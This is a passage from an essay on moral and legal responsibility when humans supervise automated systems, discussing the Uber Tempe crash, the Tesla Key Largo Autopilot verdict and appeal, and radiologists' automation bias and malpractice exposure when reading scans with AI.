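| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
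| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly ahead; too late to steer round it; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | |
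| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for such crossings and operators told investigators that they saw them often.

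Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they programmed the software to wait one second before braking very hard to avoid a collision, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn her when the second began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

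The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo which system should take priority, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

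### What Vasquez and Uber could have done

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver in Vasquez's position would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Nothing blocked the view. Vasquez had finished at least three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and was not allowed to use a phone at the wheel.

For about a third of the time the car was moving, the operator was looking down towards the place where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. Her account was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but its data showed no such use. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the programme and had been reading work messages.

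Uber could also have prevented the crash. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. Then it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's. Uber had reason to expect trouble, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

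The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It said the contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state had not required Uber to apply for permission or show that its tests were safe.

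The NTSB does not assign blame when it states a "probable cause," and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The agency investigates in order to recommend changes, so it can list both a distracted operator and a careless employer without deciding how much blame each deserves.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Vasquez broke a rule she knew about, but her job was one that people do badly. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move in small steps round a blank dial for two hours and to report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement, and it affects even people who are trying hard. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the crash happened.

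Automation complacency, which the NTSB discusses at length, has more to do with the operator's expectations. Someone who has watched a machine work properly many times checks it less often. Researchers have found this effect among air traffic controllers and in aircraft crashes, and people are worse at spotting failures in machines that rarely fail. Improving the software can therefore make the person supervising it less useful. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch for failures the designers could not anticipate, which is hard to do well for long.

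A supervisor who notices a problem still needs time to understand it and act. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system told Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alarm before the impact with Herzberg sounded only 0.2 seconds ahead. Volvo's warning would have come 2.5 seconds ahead, according to Volvo's simulations. A driver may react faster to a collision warning than to a routine handover, but the comparison suggests that Uber's switching off the automatic brakes mattered more than the loss of the warning.

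None of this fully excuses Vasquez. The video shows her putting a phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began. Someone who brings along a distraction has less of an excuse than someone whose attention drifts after half an hour of empty road. If the investigators are right about what she was looking at, research on vigilance is better evidence that Uber should have expected her to look away than that she was blameless.

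### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. The local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest, so Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, took the case. In March 2019, she wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain why. The NTSB adopted its report eight months later.

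In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber answered the NTSB's questions and changed how it tested cars, but no court examined its decisions to remove the second operator or switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a complex system and the companies behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure over which she had little control.

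One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A control panel light led the operators to think that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions the autopilot normally handled. All 228 people on board died. Elish argues that in both cases public discussion focused on human error and paid less attention to how the design had set people up to fail.

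Vasquez fits this description only partly. She had more control than the Air France pilots, since she had a clear view of the road and only needed to press the brake, and she probably deserved some blame. She looks like a crumple zone because prosecutors pursued nobody else, although managers at Uber had decided how many people would watch the road and whether anyone would check on them. Suppose a company gave every operator the same job and the same unmonitored phone, and one in twenty watched television. Punishing the unlucky one who hit somebody might deter the others a little, but it would do nothing about the company's decision to run the tests that way.

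### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Model S in the Florida Keys after dark with Autopilot on. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver must stay attentive. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

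Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, alleging that Autopilot was defective. They said that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they paid attention, and that the emergency brakes did not react to a vehicle standing outside the car's lane. One of their experts was Mary Cummings, who came up with the idea of the moral buffer. They also accused Tesla of failing to warn drivers and of overselling the system. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

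The evidence included data that Tesla had said it could not recover. According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the data with a hacker's help, and it showed that the car had detected the hazard seconds before the impact but did not brake.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) agreed that the car had detected the Tahoe but said the detection came from "shadow mode", software that runs in the background to collect data for developing new features and cannot brake or steer. If that is right, the data proves only that the sensors could pick up the Tahoe, not that a working safety system failed. That leaves open whether Tesla should have connected such detections to the brakes. Tesla said that doing so in 2019 would have made cars brake for things that were not there, the worry that led Uber's engineers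 to delay braking.

In its motion, Tesla says the judge had found no bad faith in its handling of the data and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, an article on a trade site that is openly critical of Tesla, reports that in October 2025, after that motion, the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data. A company that does not produce its records is much harder to hold accountable, whether or not the records show a fault.

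### Dividing the fault

In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Reports of the award differ because some count only what Tesla owes. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) gives $329 million, which includes all the compensation the jury set for the plaintiffs' injuries. Tesla's motion refers to a judgment of $243 million. That is Tesla's share of the compensation plus all of the punitive damages, which the jury awarded against Tesla alone.

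| | Jury's full figure | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

So the 33% that people quote accounts for less than a fifth of what Tesla has to pay. The punitive damages also reflect a harsher judgement of the company than the percentage does. According to Tesla's motion, Florida law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Tesla denies that the evidence came close to this, and cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against it in a case it calls materially identical. The civil jury awarded them anyway, and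 so found something close to criminal fault at Tesla. No jury ever considered whether Uber was criminally at fault.

Percentages are a sensible way to divide damages but a poor measure of blame. The shares must add up to 100, so whatever the jury adds to Tesla's it must take from McGee's, but one party's blame need not reduce the other's. McGee was driving at 62 mph without looking at the road, and that is no less reckless because Tesla may have encouraged him to trust the car. A jury that splits fault this way also cannot say that some of it belongs to nobody, so if there were a responsibility gap in a crash like this one, the percentages would not show it.

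### Was McGee solely at fault?

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He knew the junction, had driven there dozens of times, and had always braked for the stop sign himself. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla says that no car in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. It also argues that holding manufacturers liable for drivers like McGee will discourage new safety features, because almost any such feature may tempt a few people to be reckless.

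This is a good reply to the complaint about the emergency brakes. If no car on sale could have stopped, it is hard to call this one defective for failing to stop, and few drivers expect a car to brake while they are pressing the accelerator. It also raises the question of how much Autopilot was driving, if at all, in the last 20 seconds.

It is less convincing as an answer to the complaints about where Autopilot worked and how it checked on drivers. Those complaints concern what McGee did before the final seconds, and whether he would have reached for his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road or had detected that he was not watching. Tesla calls this speculation, and nobody can be sure what he would have done. But the car had locked him out of Autopilot on earlier trips for not keeping his hands on the wheel, so Tesla's own system had already recorded his misuse. Tesla replies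 that those lockouts are irrelevant because his hands were on the wheel this time.

The driver was not necessarily the only cause of the crash just because a careful driver would have avoided it. A careful operator would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg too, and the NTSB still listed Uber's failings among the causes. Tesla's argument also depends on the claim that nothing it could reasonably have done would have changed McGee's behaviour, which the jury did not accept. Tesla complains that the jury was swayed by Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars and by evidence of other accidents. It may have been, but what drivers believed about Autopilot was part of the case.

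In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

### The appeal

On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek, they asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would be about $128 million and would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla's motion had argued that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

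The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company could be reckless and still bear the smaller share of the fault for a crash, so the jury's finding does not settle whether Tesla deserved punishment.

The family and Angulo answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee and that defects led to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Much of the argument concerns incentives. The three states say that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation, while an association of plaintiffs' lawyers says that punitive damages push companies to make safer products, as Curley's *Plaintiffs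 Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports. Uber's example does not help either side much. The company put a second operator back in its cars and kept Volvo's brakes on without any verdict against it, but only after someone had died and Arizona's governor had suspended its tests.

On 9 November 2026, with the appeal still undecided, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict. Curley covered the filing in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

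Few other juries have had the chance to divide fault in this way. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* describes another settlement, reached less than two months before the trial, over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire truck in California in 2023. A settlement pays the family but leaves open who was at fault, and the public learns less about what the company knew.

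### Whom people blame

Jurors start with ordinary intuitions about drivers and machines. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested these intuitions in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) by asking people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

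In some stories, the main driver was doing the right thing and the second driver wrongly took over. People mostly blamed the second driver, whether it was human or machine. In others, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. People then blamed the machine less than the human, even when the machine was the main driver.

Both real crashes resemble the stories with two mistakes. Vasquez's prosecution fits the experiment's results, and so does the jury's decision to give McGee twice as much of the fault as Tesla. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would react too weakly to faulty machines. They suggested that juries might therefore be bad at setting safety standards for cars that share control with people, and that national laws might be needed instead.

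The $200 million award looks like a strong reaction, perhaps partly because the jurors heard about a company's marketing and its missing data, while the people in the experiment read a short description of a car. People may excuse a machine because they see no one behind it, and a trial can show them the company that made it. If so, the experiment is a better guide to how people react to a news report than to how a jury will decide after hearing the evidence.

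### Car and driver as collaborators

Sven Nyholm argues that responsibility depends on who is in charge of the machine. He compares a person and a robot to an adult and a child who rob a bank together on the adult's initiative. The child acts too, but the adult is responsible because the adult directs what they do.

To find the person responsible for an automated car, he asked who supervises it, who can start it, stop it or take it over, whose wishes it follows, and who monitors and updates it. He applied these questions to two crashes in 2016. In Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. In the other crash, a Google test car hit a bus. He thought the Tesla's driver was supervising the car, but Google's engineers monitored their cars and changed the software, so he thought responsibility lay more with the company in that case.

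These questions have two answers in the Tempe case, Vasquez and Uber. Vasquez could take over at any moment, but Uber chose the route and the top speed, wrote the software, and had a camera pointed at her, so it was supervising both the car and the operator. Nyholm's approach therefore draws attention to the decisions by Uber that the prosecution of Vasquez left out, without denying that she had a job to do.

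In Key Largo it points first to McGee. He owned the car, chose the road and pressed the accelerator, and the car responded to his inputs. Tesla comes second, because it decided where Autopilot would work and how the car would monitor its driver, and it collected data from the car to develop new features. The jury ranked them in the same order.

The approach has more trouble with what McGee believed. A supervisor needs to know what he is supervising, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled McGee about the car. If they are right, he was in charge of the car in Nyholm's sense but misunderstood the job, partly because of the company that gave it to him. We would not hold a new manager fully responsible for neglecting a duty if her firm had told her that the department ran itself. But we would still blame her if she ignored clear instructions, and Tesla says it gave McGee clear and repeated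 warnings, which he did not read.

Collaboration also depends on each partner knowing what the other is doing. Uber's software delayed braking for a second, partly to let Vasquez act, but she was leaving the driving to the software. A good human partner would have noticed that she was looking down. Uber later installed cameras that detect when an operator has looked away for several seconds and alert both the operator and a supervisor. According to Tesla's motion, only four cars on the market in 2019 used cameras to watch the driver. McGee's car relied on detecting his hands on the wheel, and it detected them continuously for the last 20 seconds before the crash, while he was looking for his phone.

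## The doctor who reads a scan with AI

Many radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, now read scans with software that marks what looks abnormal. No finding counts until the radiologist signs the report, so she is in the loop. She also has advantages that Vasquez and McGee lacked, because the scan does not move and she is already looking at it. If human supervision can close responsibility gaps anywhere, it should be able to do so here.

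Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness in one arm, and a radiologist has to decide whether his CT scan shows bleeding in his brain. A clot-dissolving drug can help if a clot caused his stroke, but it can do severe harm if he is bleeding. The radiologist reads the scan with AI software, which may be right or wrong, and she may follow or override it.

| | She follows it | She overrides it |
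|---|---|---|
| The software is right | Correct report, no harm | Wrong report. She is badly exposed, because she had a correct warning and rejected it |
| The software is wrong | Wrong report. She is exposed because she signed it, and the hospital and the supplier may be too | Correct report, no harm, and usually nobody hears about it |

Malpractice liability traditionally depends on whether a doctor departed from customary care, and AI has made it harder to say what is customary. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The review also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service (NHS) in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

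When the doctor follows wrong advice from the software, other people may have known more than she did. The supplier knows how often its software misses a bleed, and the hospital decides how many scans she reads in an hour. But her signature is on the report, so she could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking blame that partly belongs to them. When she overrides the software, a court will hear about it only if she was wrong. She may have correctly overruled it fifty times that year, but the court won't see those cases because patients don't sue over correct reports.

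### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors would treat a radiologist who uses AI in a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, he had missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the software had either found the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned its error rate.

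In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with half when the software had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the software had found it. About 260 people read each version, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly three-quarters is unlikely to be.

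Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suspects that people think of AI as magic. The jurors may also have had a good reason, since a warning is evidence, and a doctor who has been warned comes closer to meeting the knowledge condition than one who has not. How much closer depends on how often the warnings are false, so a fair juror needs to know the error rate. Among participants who read that the software had also missed the bleed, half sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were also told how often a scan it cleared turned out to be abnormal.

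Jurors also find it hard to set aside hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that lay people struggle to excuse an expert for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it. Software makes this worse for the doctor by leaving a record that it marked the right place before the patient was harmed.

The same group then tested whether her way of working matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the software had flagged. Among those told that he read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) of those told that he read it first without the software and then again with it. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions,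 so participants seem to have given the doctor credit for forming his own view. Nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also protect him when the software misses the bleed, according to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries about what doctors will learn from such verdicts. He says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests. In a 2026 survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the software. Sánchez considers it an untested hypothesis that AI leads doctors to order more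 defensive tests, so Baird's worry is plausible but unproven.

Similar results hold for treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice and whose patient was then harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. Participants judged a doctor who had given a woman with ovarian cancer either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, rating from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

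| American adults' average rating | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was. The difference is small on a seven-point scale, but the drug and the harm were the same. German physicians also gave the lowest rating to a doctor who rejected AI advice to use the standard dose. So lay jurors who overrate the software may not be the only source of pressure to agree with it.

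### How wrong advice changes a reading

Jurors assume that a competent radiologist could have ignored bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested that assumption by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and place each in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

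| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Sánchez points out that no clinic's software is wrong nearly as often as the software in the study, and that no patient depended on these readings, so the figures do not show how large the effect is in practice. They still matter for blame, because if negligence means falling below what a reasonably careful colleague would do, and most colleagues follow the same wrong suggestion, it is hard to call one of them negligent. A hospital that knows about the effect and does nothing has less excuse than the doctor.

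In a newer experiment with real software, reported in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the images. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers (about ten) without the software and 39% (between five and six) with it.

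False alarms did less damage than missed cancers. On 14 healthy scans that the software had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. They seem to have been able to check a mark and dismiss it, but they had no mark to check when the software missed a cancer. In those cases, their eyes settled on fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advised suppliers to set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. Suppliers can therefore prevent some of these errors, and now have reason to know it. The study was small, though, and the researchers had deliberately included many of the software's errors in the test.

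A radiologist is unlikely to notice such a slight change in her own gaze. In the survey of 65 radiologists, only four said they looked less carefully after the software had called a scan negative. Their answers may be accurate, but people are bad at noticing this kind of lapse in themselves. A radiologist can know that automation bias exists and still be unable to tell when it is affecting her. That partly excuses her for the missed cancer, but not for reading the scan in a way that makes the bias more likely. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the software's.

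Doctors sometimes read a scan correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate. In the simulation behind *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists put mammograms into BI-RADS categories and decided what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases where a trainee had chosen the right category but the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the trainee changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. This is harder to excuse than a missed cancer, because the trainee had the knowledge and did not act on it.

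Other evidence is more favorable to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader checked a first reading by either an AI or a person. The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when an AI had made it. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same bad advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of the problem is how people take advice, though a human adviser can share the blame when the advice is wrong.

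Used well, such software finds more cancers. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading work by 44%. But Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced Polish endoscopists who, when working without AI, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before and after the introduction, and the decline may have other causes. If AI did cause it, a clinic that relies on doctors to catch the software's errors may be weakening their ability to do so.

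### Overriding only when sure

Suppose a screening clinic tells its radiologist to override the software only when she is sure. Of 10,000 women, 80 have breast cancer, which is close to the rate in MASAI, including cancers found between screenings. I invented the other numbers.

The software flags 68 of the 80 cancers and 300 healthy women. On her own judgement, the radiologist would wrongly dismiss 8 of those cancers (she is sure about 2) and rightly dismiss 200 of the false alarms (sure about 100). She would also spot 6 of the 12 cancers the software missed (sure about 2) and call back 60 healthy women it had cleared (sure about 10).

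| | She uses her own judgement | She overrides only when sure |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed because she overrode a correct flag | 8 | 2 |
| Cancers missed after the software cleared the scan | 6 | 10 |
| All cancers missed | 14 | 12 |
| Healthy women called back | 160 | 210 |
| Verdicts against her if every woman with a missed cancer sued | 9 | 6.5 |

The last row is only a rough guide because it borrows the mock jurors' figures for the brain bleed, 75% when the software had found it and 50% when it had not. The rule catches two more cancers but raises fifty more false alarms. It also moves the harm from some women to others, because it catches six cancers she would have dismissed and misses four she would have caught.

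Those four women have a strong complaint. The radiologist suspected cancer but let it go because the clinic had told her to. She can point to the rule, and the supplier can point to its published error rate. The manager who wrote the rule is answerable to the women because, like the manager at the bank, the manager knew there would be some errors. The manager may have a good answer, since the rule saved more women than it harmed. In court, though, it would look as if the doctor and the software had both missed the cancer, so the manager might never have to explain the rule.

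Suppose instead that the radiologist can spot 10 of the 12 cancers that the software misses, but is still sure of only 2. She would now miss 10 cancers on her own judgement and still miss 12 under the rule, but the rule would reduce the expected verdicts against her from 7 to 6.5. It would protect her while making screening worse for patients, and she and the manager might both sincerely believe that it was making screening safer. They can find out only by recording what she thought each time she disagreed with the software and what happened to the patient. Pesapane recommends writing one line for every disagreement.

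### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Neither the software nor the radiologist would have found two of the 12 cancers in that last case. Perhaps nobody is to blame for those. Radiologists missed cancers long before they had software, and Giubilini argues in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that talk of responsibility gaps in medicine reveals obligations that doctors already had. Still, the women will want somebody to respond to them, and several philosophers have asked whether a person who is not at fault can or should do so.

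Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether a person can close one by choosing to. People can change what they owe each other by speaking, as a patient does when she consents to an operation. Kiener thinks taking responsibility can work the same way. He argues that a person can make herself answerable for a harm after it has happened, even if she does not deserve blame for it. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's idea of volunteering for blame in advance.

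Kiener's proposal adds little for the radiologist. She signed the report and helped cause the harm, so on Duff's account she owes the woman an explanation whether or not she offers one. The proposal would make more difference for people less directly involved, such as the supplier's engineers, who could otherwise say the matter had nothing to do with them. But they have the least reason to come forward, and their lawyers will probably tell them not to.

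Goetze, in *Mind the Gap* (2022), explains that those engineers seem to escape blame because they are far from the harm, many people share the work, and nobody can fully predict what the system will do. Goetze's answer is moral entanglement, the idea that some harms are so closely tied to a person's role that she ought to take responsibility for them even though she is not to blame, much as a parent apologises for a window his child has broken. This gives the engineers a reason to take responsibility, which adds to Kiener's account of how a person can do so.

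I find this persuasive for a small team whose software does one job in a hospital they know. It is less clear how entangled an engineer is if she spent three weeks cleaning data for a model that another company later bought. Her shame or regret would be understandable, but it would not tell the patient why the software missed the cancer or stop it from missing the next one. The supplying company can do both, and it has more control over the software than any of its engineers.

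Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that healthcare AI whose workings nobody can inspect creates responsibility gaps, which cause serious moral problems if left unaddressed. They say the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault, and conclude that hospitals may use such AI if these people do so.

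If the supplier, the hospital and the radiologist each accept a share of responsibility, the woman has three parties to turn to, but the software misses the same cancers as before. A hospital should not be able to make a poor tool acceptable by promising to apologise for it. The proposal works better as one condition among several, alongside evidence that the tool helps patients. Whether the sharing is voluntary also matters. A junior radiologist who accepts responsibility because her contract requires it has not volunteered, and the hospital may have given her a share that belongs to its managers. Researchers who build the models are another difficult case, as Willem, Buyx and Müller (2025) point out in *Publication on Responsibility in Healthcare AI* when introducing their study of how researchers see their responsibility once their work leaves the laboratory.

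Kiener has since moved away from the idea of a gap. In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), he argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm and the difficulty is dealing with all of them. The clinic case supports his view, since the radiologist, the manager and the supplier could each have prevented some of the missed cancers. If a patient sues only the radiologist, the manager and the supplier do not have to answer for their part.

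There is also a practical reason to keep people responsible. According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch thinks that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. But Baird worries that a doctor who fears a verdict may agree with the software to protect herself. Both can be true, depending on what she has to answer for. Having to explain how she reached her reading gives her a reason to examine the scan herself, but if she expects trouble only when she disagrees with the software, she has a reason to stop disagreeing.

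### Are some gaps welcome?

All these proposals assume that it would be better if somebody took responsibility. Danaher defends responsibility gaps for a different kind of decision. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care and both will probably die without it. Whatever the doctor decides, she will fail somebody who had a claim on her help, and she may feel guilty about it for years even if she chose well.

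Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes three ways of coping with such a choice. In illusionism, the doctor persuades herself that the choice was not tragic, perhaps by deciding that the second patient would have died anyway. In delegation, she passes the choice to someone else, such as a colleague. In responsibilisation, she makes the choice and accepts the effect on her own peace of mind. Each has benefits and drawbacks. Delegating to a colleague shifts the burden to him, while delegating to a machine burdens nobody. Danaher argues that we get this benefit only if we accept that some responsibility gaps are good, because if people still blame the doctor for the machine's choice, she bears the burden after all.

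Lang and colleagues recommend something close to the third of these strategies and regard an unaddressed gap as a serious moral problem. Their disagreement with Danaher is smaller than it looks, because they are concerned mainly with harm caused by black-box systems. A missed cancer, like the bank's refusal, is simply an error, so Danaher can want someone to answer for it while wanting nobody to feel guilty about the bed.

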